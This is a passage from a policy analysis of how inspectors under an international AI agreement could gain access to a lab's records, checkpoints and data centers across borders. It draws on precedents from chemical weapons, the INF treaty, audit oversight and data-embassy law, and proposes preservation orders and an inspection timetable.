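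Governments would resist a clause this broad. China would not let American inspectors take away anything it called a state secret, and the United States would presumably insist on the same protection. If each state could apply a secrecy exception as it liked, inspectors would have little more access than they had without the clause. Governments would accept the clause more readily if it guaranteed disclosure only for a short list of items, such as job times, chip counts, account names and storage locations, and let more sensitive material stay where it was.

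It should also protect preservation orders without exception. A state gives up very little when P keeps a file unchanged on a server inside that state, but the inspectors lose the file for good if L erases it. Companies may contest even these orders. Nuctech asked the court to suspend the Commission's instruction to preserve its mailboxes as well as the demand to hand them over.

### Review inside the country

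Inspectors could examine code, transcripts and checkpoints where the data is. This suits AI research quite well, because a large model needs many chips to run, so inspectors could test it more easily in P's hall than in an office in their home country.

Inspectors could also take home proof of what they had examined without taking the data. A standard program can reduce a file of any size to a 32-byte fingerprint, and even a small change to the file changes the fingerprint. Inspectors in State C could fingerprint the stored checkpoint while colleagues in State A fingerprinted L's own copy. If the fingerprints matched, the files would be identical, and no part of the model would have crossed the border. Both copies would have to be in the same form, since encrypting a file changes its fingerprint.

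Reading data inside a country can still count as exporting it. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Letting a Chinese inspector read controlled code in San Francisco could therefore create the same legal problem as sending the code to Beijing. Review inside the country needs its own exemption, which should also cover the inspectors' notes.

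It also gives the host more influence over the result. The host state would probably provide the room and want to check every device in it, and it could slow the work by disputing what the inspectors were allowed to write down. But foreign inspectors could not work there without the host's agreement, because a blocking order like China's forbids assistance with a foreign investigation wherever the assistance takes place. Although the Foreign Subsidies Regulation provides for inspections outside the EU, Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission needs the other country's cooperation. Nuctech's mailboxes are an example of what happens when an authority tries to avoid asking for that cooperation.

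### Licenses before the research starts

In the source-code case, the company applied for its license after promising to send the code, and was refused about two months later. A lab could avoid this by getting permission before using a region for research. The license would name the kinds of record that inspectors could take abroad and the kinds they could only read on site. If State B refused, L would have to run its experiments elsewhere, and the inspectors would not lose access to any records.

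A prior license would also make disputes easier to judge. The European courts gave Nuctech's argument little weight partly because the company had not shown that it had asked for approval. If L had to apply before it began, everyone would know whether the government or the lab was the obstacle.

Licenses are less useful if the host state changes its policy, since State B could revoke L's license as late as the morning the inspectors arrived. To reduce this risk, the agreement could require the license to remain valid for all research done while it was in force, plus the 12-month look-back period. P could also send a copy of each job record to State A as soon as the job started. State A would then keep those copies even if a later ban stopped new records from leaving.

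No single remedy suits all of Lab L's data.

| Evidence | Does it need to cross a border? | Most suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| P's usage records in State B | Yes, for comparison with L's logs | A prior license, with copies sent as jobs start |
| The agent's transcript in State A | Usually not | Review at L's offices, with an exemption from export rules |
| The checkpoint in State B | No, a fingerprint may be enough | Review in P's hall |
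| The copy in State C | Only if State C bars inspectors | An order to L to retrieve it, if State C allows this |

The last row is the hardest because State C has joined no treaty and has no reason to issue a license. State A can order L to bring the checkpoint back, since L controls it, but State C can forbid the transfer. If L then said that State C's law prevented it from complying, State A could answer, much as the General Court's president answered Nuctech, that L had been free to store its data elsewhere.

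The agreement could make that answer a rule by letting declared labs keep research data only in countries that have already agreed to let inspectors see it. L would have to move its backups out of State C before the agreement took effect. If it left one there and State C blocked access, inspectors could count the missing checkpoint against L, as the Commission does when a company withholds its records. This would be harsh on a lab whose storage service made the copy automatically, so L should have a short period to report such copies and delete or retrieve them without penalty.

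## Whose consent is needed when the data center stands in another country?

State A can order Lab L to bring its checkpoint back from State C because L's staff and bank accounts are in State A, but it can't send officials into State C to collect the disks. A state may make rules about what its companies do abroad, but under international law its officials may not carry out searches or seizures, or question people, on another state's territory unless that state agrees.

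A state needs permission to enforce its laws on another state's territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this rule in 1927, after the French steamer Lotus sank a Turkish ship on the high seas and Turkey arrested the French officer of the watch when the Lotus reached Istanbul. The court held that Turkey could prosecute him for what he had done at sea, since its officials had acted on Turkish soil. They would have needed French permission to arrest him in France. The same limit applies to data centers. Lawfare notes that American regulators have no jurisdiction over the many data centers being built overseas, and so have few ways to set security standards there.

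P's permission is not enough either. P may show a journalist around its hall in State B, but foreign inspectors would be doing official work there, which only State B can allow.

The rule is less clear for inspectors who stay at home and log in to machines in State B. The American judge in the Google case thought such a search took place where agents read the copy, while China treated the EU's demand for Nuctech's mailboxes as an intrusion. An agreement could avoid this dispute if host states consented to remote reading as well as visits.

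### Agreeing once, on joining

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention consent to inspections on their territory when they join. The inspection rules in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* also cover facilities that belong to one state and stand in another, by separating two roles:

- The host state is the one on whose territory "facilities or areas of another State" are subject to inspection.
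- The inspected state is normally the one where the inspection takes place, or the one with jurisdiction or control over the place. If the facility belongs to one member and stands in another state, the inspected state is the member it belongs to.

If the site is a military base abroad, for example, the state that owns the base deals with the inspectors and has all the rights and duties of an inspected state. The host country, if it is a member, must "facilitate" the visit and give the team the support it needs to do its work on time. Other members must let the team cross their territory on the way.

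Under the OPCW's procedure, both the host state and the inspected state can reject inspectors for a facility abroad. The OPCW's staff send every member a list of names, and a member accepts any name it doesn't reject in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. If the two states each rejected a different 20 names from a list of 100, 60 inspectors could still visit. Either state may object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect after 30 days, and a state can't remove anyone from an inspection team once it has received notice of the inspection. An AI agreement could adopt the same procedure, which would settle a point that the MIRI draft leaves unclear.

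Members must also issue inspectors' visas in advance, valid for at least two years, so a host can't delay a team by processing its paperwork slowly. The inspected state chooses escorts, and the host may add its own.

Inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats while they are in the country, and they keep it afterwards for their official acts. The host may not arrest them or search their records, and they may send coded messages to their headquarters. Their approved equipment is also protected, but the inspected state may check at the airport that each item is what the inspectors say it is.

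Inspectors with immunity must still respect local law. If State B banned the export of P's usage records, it could not arrest an inspector who took a copy home, but it could complain that she had abused her immunity. The two sides would then have to consult. Because immunity doesn't settle whether the record may leave the country, an AI agreement would still need a clause that lifts blocking laws such as State B's export ban.

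These rules don't fit Lab L well because they concern a state's facilities, and L is a private company. When an American company runs a chemical plant in Germany, Germany declares the plant and receives the inspectors. By the same reasoning, the machines that L rents from P are not facilities "of" State A. State B would be the inspected state, and State A would have no formal role in the visit. The answer might change if State A's government owned L or had rented the chips itself.

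Treating State B as the inspected state would settle the question of consent, since State B gave it on joining. It would also make the wrong government answer for the research. State B's officials could open the hall and produce P's records, but they couldn't explain why L's agent wanted 8,000 chips, and they have no power over L's staff or keys. An AI agreement would do better to define the host by who uses the machines:

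> A host state is any state where a lab declared by another state runs its research or keeps its research data, no matter who owns the machines.

State A would then remain the inspected state and answer for the experiment, while State B answered for access to the hall.

A treaty cannot bind a host state that has not joined it. When a member's facility is in such a state, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the member to take "all necessary measures" to make the inspection possible and to get the host state to accept the inspectors. If the member fails, it must demonstrate that it took those measures.

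A government could try to meet this standard just by sending polite requests. But State A can also order L to bring the checkpoint back, and the agreement could specify that State A has not taken all necessary measures until it has given that order.

### Side agreements with the hosts of American missiles

The INF Treaty had only two parties, but many of their missiles stood in other countries. All nine American operating bases were in Western Europe, with four in West Germany, two in the UK and one each in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the United States and the Soviet Union alone were responsible for carrying out the treaty, but Soviet inspectors could not visit these bases without the host countries' consent.

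The United States obtained the host countries' consent on December 11, 1987, three days after signing the INF Treaty, in a single agreement with all five. Under its terms, set out in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), a host had 90 minutes to approve the inspectors' flight after learning of their flight plan. It also had to help them reach the site within nine hours of the Soviet Union naming it.

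The hosts accepted no other duties under the treaty, and they kept a good deal of control:

- Their own laws continued to apply to anything the agreement did not cover.
- They could have an inspector struck off the list if the person had a criminal record there or in the United States, or if either country had expelled the person.
- They could examine the inspectors' equipment, choose the route to the site, nominate escorts and ask for a briefing afterwards.
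- The United States could not propose or accept changes to the inspection rules that directly affected them unless they agreed.

The United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for its bases in the host countries. It also promised to use its rights under the treaty to protect those countries if they asked.

This agreement did not include the Soviet Union, whose inspectors would be arriving. Belgium therefore exchanged notes with Moscow on February 19, 1988. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives (1988) received the agreement and the notes together as the legal framework for Soviet inspections in Belgium. The UK made a similar exchange.

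The arrangement worked. Soviet inspectors visited their first two European bases, both in West Germany, on July 4, 1988, and by the end of August they had carried out 31 inspections of American sites there and in the United States. American inspectors visited Soviet missile sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia under the same treaty. Richter adds that the Western hosts bore a considerable burden and had to set up new units in their armed forces and ministries.

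They had good reasons to accept it. They were allies of the United States, many of their citizens had protested against the missiles, and the inspections were part of removing them. State B would be in nearly the opposite position, because it earns money from L's chips and wants them to stay.

Inspectors would also find it harder to enter a data center than a missile base. American forces operated the missiles, so an order from Washington was enough to let inspectors onto a base. State A has no forces in P's hall, and if the provider were foreign, as Nscale is at the Monarch campus, State A could not order it to admit inspectors. In a side agreement on AI, State B would therefore have to promise more than Belgium did, including that it would use its own courts and police if P refused to cooperate.

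Nine hours would also give L time to empty its storage, so State B should agree to send P a preservation order as soon as it receives notice of the visit.

The treaty's definition of a host would need less change. According to the text at the Reagan Library, a basing country was any third country where the missiles, launchers or their support structures had been located at any time after November 1, 1987, not counting missiles and launchers in transit. Because the date was fixed, a country remained a host after the last missile left. Similarly, the 12-month look-back period would keep State B a host after L moved its work elsewhere. The transit exception would exclude countries that a checkpoint only passed through by cable.

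Side agreements take more work to negotiate as the number of host countries grows. The INF Treaty had seven basing countries, while Richardson and colleagues found data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. If only 20 of those countries hosted declared labs, and each exchanged notes with both the United States and China, diplomats would have to negotiate 40 sets of notes. A standard text that any host could sign would save most of that work.

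### One visit at a time

European financial supervisors need to examine cloud providers whose machines are outside the EU, but no treaty gives them a way to do it. Article 36 of DORA, the EU law on technology in finance, lets them ask for consent to each visit (*Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer outside the Union*, 2022).

A supervisor must first find that it can't achieve its aims through the provider's EU subsidiary or at premises inside the EU. It may then visit any premises abroad that the provider owns or uses to serve EU financial firms, if the visit meets four conditions:

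1. The supervisor considers the visit necessary to do its job fully and effectively.
2. The visit directly concerns technology services to financial firms in the EU.
3. The provider consents.
4. The supervisor has officially notified the relevant authority of the other country, and that authority has not objected.

Under the fourth condition, nobody has to sign anything, and the visit can go ahead if the foreign authority stays silent. This helps a government that would tolerate an inspection but doesn't want to approve one publicly.

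Supervisors have fewer powers abroad than at home. They may request information, enter the premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to talk. But Article 36 omits their powers to seal rooms and records, summon the provider's representatives, and request records of data traffic. AI inspectors would need those powers. A seal could stop P's staff from removing disks during the visit, and traffic records would show whether a checkpoint had left the region.

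The EU's supervisory authorities are also supposed to make cooperation arrangements with their foreign counterparts, so that they don't have to arrange each visit from scratch. These arrangements create no legal obligations for the EU or its members. They set out how the foreign authority communicates its consent and how the two sides exchange information, and they can allow a representative of the foreign authority to join the inspection. If a visit is impossible, the supervisor works from the documents it has, explains what it could not check, and takes that gap into account in its recommendations to the provider.

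State B could use the same procedure, but it would first need an office to receive the notice. A European bank supervisor can usually write to another bank supervisor, but many countries have no authority responsible for AI research. The procedure would also need a deadline, because Article 36 does not say how long the foreign authority has to object. An AI agreement might treat 24 hours of silence as consent, provided P was already under a preservation order.

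The provider's veto is harder to justify. A cloud company with a good reputation has little reason to refuse a bank supervisor, but P could lose its largest customer if inspectors found a violation. A ban on renting from uncooperative providers would remove the veto in practice, leaving only State B free to refuse on the day of an inspection.

### Access that can lapse

American audit inspectors have worked in China since 2022 under an agreement that either government could end. Companies that sell shares in the United States must have their accounts audited, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors. Many Chinese companies listed there use audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. In December 2021 the PCAOB announced that it could not inspect those firms completely "because of positions taken by PRC authorities", which the firms themselves could not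 have changed.

Under a law Congress had passed in 2020, the US securities regulator would ban trading in a company's shares if the authorities denied complete access to its auditors for three years in a row, according to CCH. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

China agreed to PCAOB inspections on August 26, 2022. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said the promised access had "no loopholes and no exceptions", according to Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’*. Her staff tested that promise in Hong Kong from September to November, the National Law Review reports. They chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. TMTPost writes that the inspectors saw complete audit papers, kept the information they needed and could take testimony from everyone involved in the audits. In December the PCAOB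 withdrew its finding that China was blocking inspections.

The inspectors examined eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven, including all four at KPMG Huazhen. According to NYSSCPA, such a deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work, so it does not prove that the company's accounts were false. Williams said such high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection. The two firms audited 40% of the relevant market, according to CFO Dive, and the PCAOB expected to cover 99% of it by the end of 2023. In November 2023 it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. These results suggest that the access was real, since inspectors on a visit staged by the host would probably have found less.

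The inspections continue. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched one in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board. The visit came as Washington was examining the agreement more closely, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The board must consider at least once a year whether it still has complete access. No finding against any country is currently in effect, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*.

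China refused the EU in the Nuctech case but admitted American auditors, and the threat to its companies' shares probably explains much of the difference. The PCAOB said access was "only possible because of the leverage" the 2020 law created, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The PCAOB had also made an agreement with the Chinese authorities before it tested the firms, whereas the European Commission demanded the mailboxes directly from Nuctech's subsidiaries.

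An AI agreement could use the PCAOB's tests almost unchanged. Each year its members would ask whether inspectors had chosen the halls themselves, seen P's complete records, kept what they needed and questioned the staff they wanted. If State B failed the tests, declared labs would have to stop using data centers there.

But the PCAOB's timetable would be far too slow. Audit papers describe a year that is already over, so they are still useful to an inspector who reads them months late. L could run four six-hour experiments a day on the same 8,000 chips, or 1,460 in a year, while the members waited for the next review. If State B blocked a visit, L should have to suspend its research there within days and resume only when inspectors got in.

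The PCAOB precedent is also one-sided. American inspectors went to China because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and China had no similar leverage to demand access to auditors in New York. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would both insist on access, and each would need something to withhold if the other stopped allowing inspections.

### Data centers under another country's law

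Some host countries have given up part of their authority over a data center, or plan to. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) traces these "data embassies" to the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia.

Estonia realized how much it depended on its computers at home, and in June 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its land, population and business registers in a data center at Betzdorf. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. The Estonian agreement protects the data in the spirit of the Vienna Convention, under which a host country's officials need the guest country's permission to enter its embassy.

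A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign countries apply their own laws to designated cloud environments inside Bahrain, once Bahrain has approved the provider. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia opened a public consultation on a broader proposal, a Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub. The law was still a draft in May 2026.

None of these arrangements was designed for arms inspectors, so the last column of this table is an inference from whose law applies.

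| Arrangement | Whose law or protection applies | Who would probably have to admit inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia and Monaco in Luxembourg | The guest's data has protection like an embassy's | Luxembourg to the country, the guest to its data |
| Bahrain's 2018 law | The foreign country's law, in approved cloud environments | Bahrain to the building, the foreign country to the data |
| Saudi private hub | Only the guest country's law | Saudi Arabia to the country, the guest to the hub |
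| Saudi extended hub | The guest country's law, for work the operator hosts for itself or its users | Saudi Arabia, the guest and the operator |
| Saudi virtual hub | The law of the foreign state that each customer designates | Saudi Arabia, the provider and each customer's designated state |

A data embassy could make Lab L easier to inspect. If State B placed L's part of the hall under State A's law, State A could open L's files there, and State B's blocking law might no longer apply to them. State B would still control the border and the road to the hall, but it would have given up much of its power to object.

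A virtual hub could have the opposite effect. One hall might contain machines under the laws of ten countries, and inspectors following a job from rack to rack could need a new permission at each one. If the final Saudi law let customers choose which state's law applies, a lab could also pick a state that had joined no agreement. L could then keep its chips in State B and place its data under State C's authority.

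The chemical convention covers places on a member's territory that are under a non-member's jurisdiction or control. The member must take all the measures necessary to secure access that would be required of an inspected state and a host state. If it fails to secure access, it must demonstrate that it took those measures. An AI agreement could go further and forbid members from giving another state jurisdiction or control over a declared lab's research on their territory unless that state had accepted inspections.

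The two countries should settle this when they negotiate the data embassy. The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework for such negotiations in May 2026. It covers immunities, access rights and disclosure to third parties, and it recommends logging every request for access so that an independent body, such as a joint commission, can review the requests. Negotiators could add a right of entry for treaty inspectors to these terms.

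### What States B and C could accept

The five approaches would work differently for a member such as State B and an outsider such as State C.

| Approach | State B, a member | State C, not a member |
|---|---|---|
| Consent on joining | Covers every visit the agreement allows | Does not apply, so State A must show that it tried |
| Side agreement | Adds practical terms, such as arrival times and escorts | Gives inspectors access without State C joining |
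| Consent to each visit | Leaves State B free to refuse at the worst moment | Probably the easiest to accept, since it promises nothing about the next visit |
| Access reviewed regularly | Shows whether State B is keeping its promise | Gives L a date by which to leave if access ends |
| Data embassy | Lets State A open L's part of the hall | Could let State A open L's stored copy, if State C agreed to give up that authority |

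State B should ideally give its consent when it joins the agreement, so that inspectors would not have to ask again while L was emptying its storage. State C is in much the same legal position as Belgium in 1987, which was not a party to the INF Treaty and admitted inspectors under separate agreements. But Belgium wanted the treaty to succeed, while State C, which hosts a storage service containing some encrypted files, may not care whether anyone examines them.

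State A's main threat is to make L leave, which would affect the two hosts very differently. L could copy its checkpoints out of State C in an afternoon, so the threat would be easy to carry out there, but State C would lose only some storage fees. Carrying it out in State B would be expensive for everyone. P earns about $350 million a year from L's 20,000 chips, at an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, and L would need to find another hall with 30 megawatts of power. State B therefore has more to lose than State C, but also more reason to doubt that State A would follow through.

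### Why a host might refuse, and what it might ask for

State B could have honest reasons to keep inspectors out. Its own ministries might rent machines in the same hall. Inspectors with diplomatic immunity could be spies, and State B could do little more than expel them. Other customers might move to a country that promised to keep foreign officials out of the building.

Inspection reports could also help an attacker. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators. A host in such a region would not want a rival's inspectors to take home a plan of those systems. It could reasonably ask them to leave the plan in a sealed room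 on site and report only the number of chips and the results of their checks on P's records.

Some requests would be easy to grant. State B might ask for its own escorts, a briefing after each visit and a limit on the number of visits a year. It might also ask for someone else to pay. The OPCW reimburses an inspected state for the inspectors' transport, meals and working space, while the United States paid for the meals, lodging and services it requested from its hosts under the INF Treaty.

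A host could ask for much more, most likely advanced chips, since governments already bargain over them. CNAS (2025) advised the United States to continue building secure data centers with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking it in computing power. Such a deal could also require the host to admit a joint team of inspectors. But China might object if the United States gave each host another 50,000 chips in exchange for its consent, because every shipment would add to the American-supplied computing power that the inspectors had to track.

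State B might also use its consent as leverage in an unrelated dispute, for example by threatening to bar inspectors unless State A lowered a tariff. Brookings warns that host states may gain such leverage as American AI companies come to depend on foreign data centers, and that moving out would be costly. State A should therefore bargain before the first chips arrive, while State B still wants the investment and L can still build elsewhere.

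## How would one inspection of several sites be carried out?

Even if States B and C agree to admit inspectors, the inspectors would need most of a day to reach Lab L's offices in State A and P's hall in State B. L could copy a checkpoint out of the region in 19 minutes and erase a master key in under a second, so an inspection that starts when the inspectors arrive would start too late.

Deletion threatens the evidence more than copying does. When L copies a checkpoint to another region, the original stays in the hall until somebody deletes it. P's staff can therefore preserve most of the evidence by stopping deletions remotely, long before inspectors arrive.

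### A timetable written for chemical weapons

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, and the convention sets deadlines for each step. According to the treaty text published by the OPCW, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organization's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Council members may vote against it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accusing nor the accused state takes part in the decision. Such an inspection is much harder to block than one under the MIRI draft, where inspections need a consensus that includes the United States and China.

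The table gives the latest time for each step at a site that the state has not declared. These times apply if the inspectors land 12 hours after the state receives notice, which is the minimum.

| Hours after notice | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The inspectors land at the agreed point of entry |
| 24 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
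| 36 | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter, secure the site and start monitoring the exits themselves |
| 120 | Talks about the perimeter end, and the inspectors get access inside |
| 204 | The inspectors finish, unless the state agrees to give them more time |

The steps before access can take five days. At a declared industrial plant they take at most 39 hours, because the boundary is normally already settled and the opening briefing is limited to three hours. An AI agreement that listed P's hall in advance could save its inspectors more than three days.

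Inside the site, the inspectors work under managed access, which means the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see and do. For example, the state may ask them to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In P's hall, inspectors could similarly choose 50 of the 2,500 servers at random.

The timetable is reasonable for a chemical plant, where the equipment is heavy and inspectors can sample the air and soil while they wait at the perimeter. It would be far too slow for Lab L. For the first 24 hours, nobody even has to record the trucks leaving the site, and L could delete every research file in State B long before the inspectors got inside.

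### No state has requested one

No government has tested this timetable in a real case. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. There has been no news of a request since that update.

Sudan has given members an obvious reason to request a challenge inspection. In October 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) urged all members to support an investigation, including a challenge inspection. Sudan denies using chemical weapons. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) reports that several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step. At the end of November, allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure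 On Sudan* (2026) still described calls for an investigation.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who work with treaty data at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that governments tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. In Lab L's case, the trigger could be the 48,000 chip-hours in P's records if they matched no registered experiment. But automatic triggers would produce false alarms, and the United States and China might be reluctant to give up control over when inspections begin.

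Members have also had less confrontational options. The OPCW has sent teams to Syria, Ukraine, the UK and several other countries at their request, under looser arrangements. The unused right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody knows whether the inspectors could meet their deadlines. By May 2025, only 144 of the 193 members had met the convention's visa requirement for inspectors or promised to, and 51 had not named a point of entry. If States A and B were two members picked at random, the chance that both were among the 144 would be about 56%.

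Asking for clarification first would be risky in an AI case. A member of the chemical convention has up to ten days to answer such a request, and L could use that time to delete files. A preservation order should therefore go out with the first question. The OPCW did something similar when it postponed a visit to a Syrian military base in 2025 for security reasons. It advised the Syrian authorities to safeguard the undeclared items where they were, and its team arrived in January 2026.

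### Stopping the deletions

The preservation orders should reach L and P in the same minute, because either company could warn the other. P would then take four steps:

1. It blocks L's accounts from deleting or overwriting any research file that already exists, both in State B and in the storage service in State C.
2. It takes a snapshot, a record of everything the storage system holds at that moment.
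3. It computes a fingerprint of each file and sends the fingerprints to the inspectors.
4. It protects its own usage records, access logs and records of outgoing traffic in the same way.

Cloud providers already sell most of what P would need. Some offer a storage lock that even the customer's most senior administrator cannot remove before a set date. They offer it partly because American securities brokers must protect certain records from undetected changes. The new element is that P would apply the lock without L's agreement.

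A snapshot takes little time because the storage system normally just keeps the old blocks when L writes new ones, without copying anything. If L had 5,000 TB of research files, storing them would cost about $100,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. L pays P roughly $29 million a month for the chips, so a false alarm would cost L relatively little as long as its permitted work could continue.

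Fingerprinting can also be quick. A processor that reads two gigabytes a second would need about two hours for a 14 TB checkpoint. If L had saved the checkpoint in 8,000 pieces, however, separate machines could each fingerprint one piece in about a second. P could then fingerprint the list of those fingerprints and send the inspectors a single 32-byte number. P would not need L's keys, because the fingerprint of an encrypted file also shows whether anyone changes it later. But a fingerprint cannot show whether L had falsified the file before the order arrived.

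Some evidence is not yet on a disk. At 4 megabytes each, the transcripts of 10,000 running agents would total only 40 gigabytes, so L could save them almost immediately. The memory of 20,000 H100 chips holds about 1,600 terabytes, and copying all of it would interrupt L's work. Having L save an ordinary checkpoint of each running job would be more practical.

The keys are the weak point in this plan, because L holds them in State A, where P cannot stop L from erasing them. Amazon's key service makes customers wait at least seven days before it deletes a master key. An agreement could require every declared lab to use a service with such a delay.

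It could also require each key to be backed up in two parts, one held by L and one by the international inspectorate. The two parts together would restore the key, but neither alone would reveal anything about it. L might object to giving foreign officials half of what they need to read its best models, but they would still need L's half, which a court could order L to produce.

### The inspection of Lab L, hour by hour

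The next table shows an invented procedure that no treaty contains. It combines preservation orders with the notice period and maximum stay of a chemical inspection. It assumes that P's hall is a declared facility and that State C has signed a side agreement.

| Hour | Step | What the law allows today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | L and P receive preservation orders | Similar orders exist, mainly for criminal cases |
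| 1 | P confirms the lock and sends the fingerprints | Needs a new rule |
| 2 | Inspectors start reading P's job records remotely | Needs a new rule and an exemption from State B's blocking law |
| 12 | One team lands in State A and another in State B | Needs the agreement, with visas issued in advance |
| 24 | Both teams enter at the same time | Needs laws in both states like the American one for chemical plants |
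| 30 | L opens the copy in State C from its offices while inspectors watch | L may open its own file, but the inspectors need State C's consent |
| 108 | The teams leave, and the lock stays in place | Existing preservation orders can last 60 to 90 days |

If the agreement let a council stop unreasonable inspections, the council could vote during the first 12 hours. The lock should stay in place during the vote, since L would lose almost nothing from it if the council called off the visit.

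By the time the teams arrived, the inspectors would have had P's job records for most of a day and would know which account had used the 8,000 chips and when. L's engineers would have had the same amount of time to agree on a story, but they could no longer delete the files that P had locked.

With a team at each site, the inspectors could test whether the offices and the hall belonged to the same operation. The team in State A could choose a random number and ask an engineer to submit a small job that displays it. If the team in State B saw the number appear on a machine in the hall, L's software controlled that machine. The team in State B could also read the serial numbers of 50 servers and ask the team in State A to find out from L's logs what each server had done on the night of the experiment.

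The inspectors might not need to visit State C to check the copy there. An engineer at L's offices could open it through L's account and fingerprint it where it was stored. If it matched the checkpoint in State B, the inspectors could examine the checkpoint there instead. They would also want the access log from State C, which would show whether anyone had copied the file again.

The chemical convention has no procedure for a joint visit like this. A request for a challenge inspection names one site and one point of entry, so the inspectors would need a separate request for each place. But when somebody may have used chemical weapons, the OPCW rules let inspectors extend their work into a neighboring member state after the organization's head has notified that state and arranged for the team's safe reception. An AI agreement should let one request cover every site that L controls, whether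 or not the countries share a border.

Existing law is most useful in the first hour of an inspection, when records need to be preserved. An American agency can, without going to a judge, require a cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, can ask one another to preserve data for at least 60 days, which is also the initial period under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation. These periods would normally be long enough, judging by chemical inspections, where inspectors must submit their final report within 30 days of finishing.

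These powers mainly serve criminal investigations, and China has not joined the Budapest Convention. State A could solve part of the problem by making it a crime to breach the AI agreement. Orders to L itself would need a clearer legal basis, because most existing preservation rules cover companies that store or carry other people's data.

### How much inspectors can do from a distance

If inspectors can read job records and compare fingerprints remotely, they may not need to visit every site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied who carried out inspections under earlier treaties, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, inspectors came from an international institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties.

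The institutions also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The test-ban treaty, for example, has a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, an average of little more than two each, so it depends on cameras, seals and automatic data transmission to monitor the sites between visits.

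Andersson Sundén and colleagues use this pattern to recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, with visits when something looks wrong and routine visits to the most important sites. Their figures measure how often treaties used remote monitoring, not how often it caught a violation. International institutions may also use remote monitoring more because they deal with large fixed facilities, which are easier to monitor than research. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so it is better treated as preliminary.

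Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a similar order for national regulators. Large data centers would first send detailed, anonymized reports of how their chips were used. Inspectors might later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the reports were correct. Belfield also describes an earlier proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The challenges would reveal nothing about the content of the work, which makes them easier to accept but much less useful for telling forbidden research from ordinary business.

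The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found during the pandemic that checking factories remotely has limits. It normally carries out hundreds of inspections a year at foreign factories that make medicines for Americans, but between March and October 2020 it carried out only three. Instead, it asked factories for records, tested products at the border and used reports from some foreign regulators. It later added live video tours, but companies could decline them, and the FDA did not count them as inspections.

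AI inspectors could do more remotely than the FDA, since most of their evidence is digital. They could read transcripts, search code and query a finished model from their own offices. But they could not count the chips in P's hall or find an unrecorded cable from there, and on a video tour the person holding the camera can avoid showing parts of the site. Staff may also speak less freely on a video call that their employer could be recording.

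Remote work also needs fewer experts. International inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agreement modeled on the chemical convention would shrink the pool of candidates further, because that convention bars citizens of the accusing and inspected states from the team. In a dispute between the United States and China, that would exclude many of the people who know how frontier labs work. A few specialists could examine records from several sites in one day if they did not have to fly between them.

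It would probably be best to use remote reading for routine checks and send inspectors to a few randomly chosen halls each year. P would not know in advance which of its reports the inspectors would compare with the machines. If there were a serious suspicion, as in Lab L's case, inspectors should still visit both the offices and the hall.

### A data center that both sides have checked

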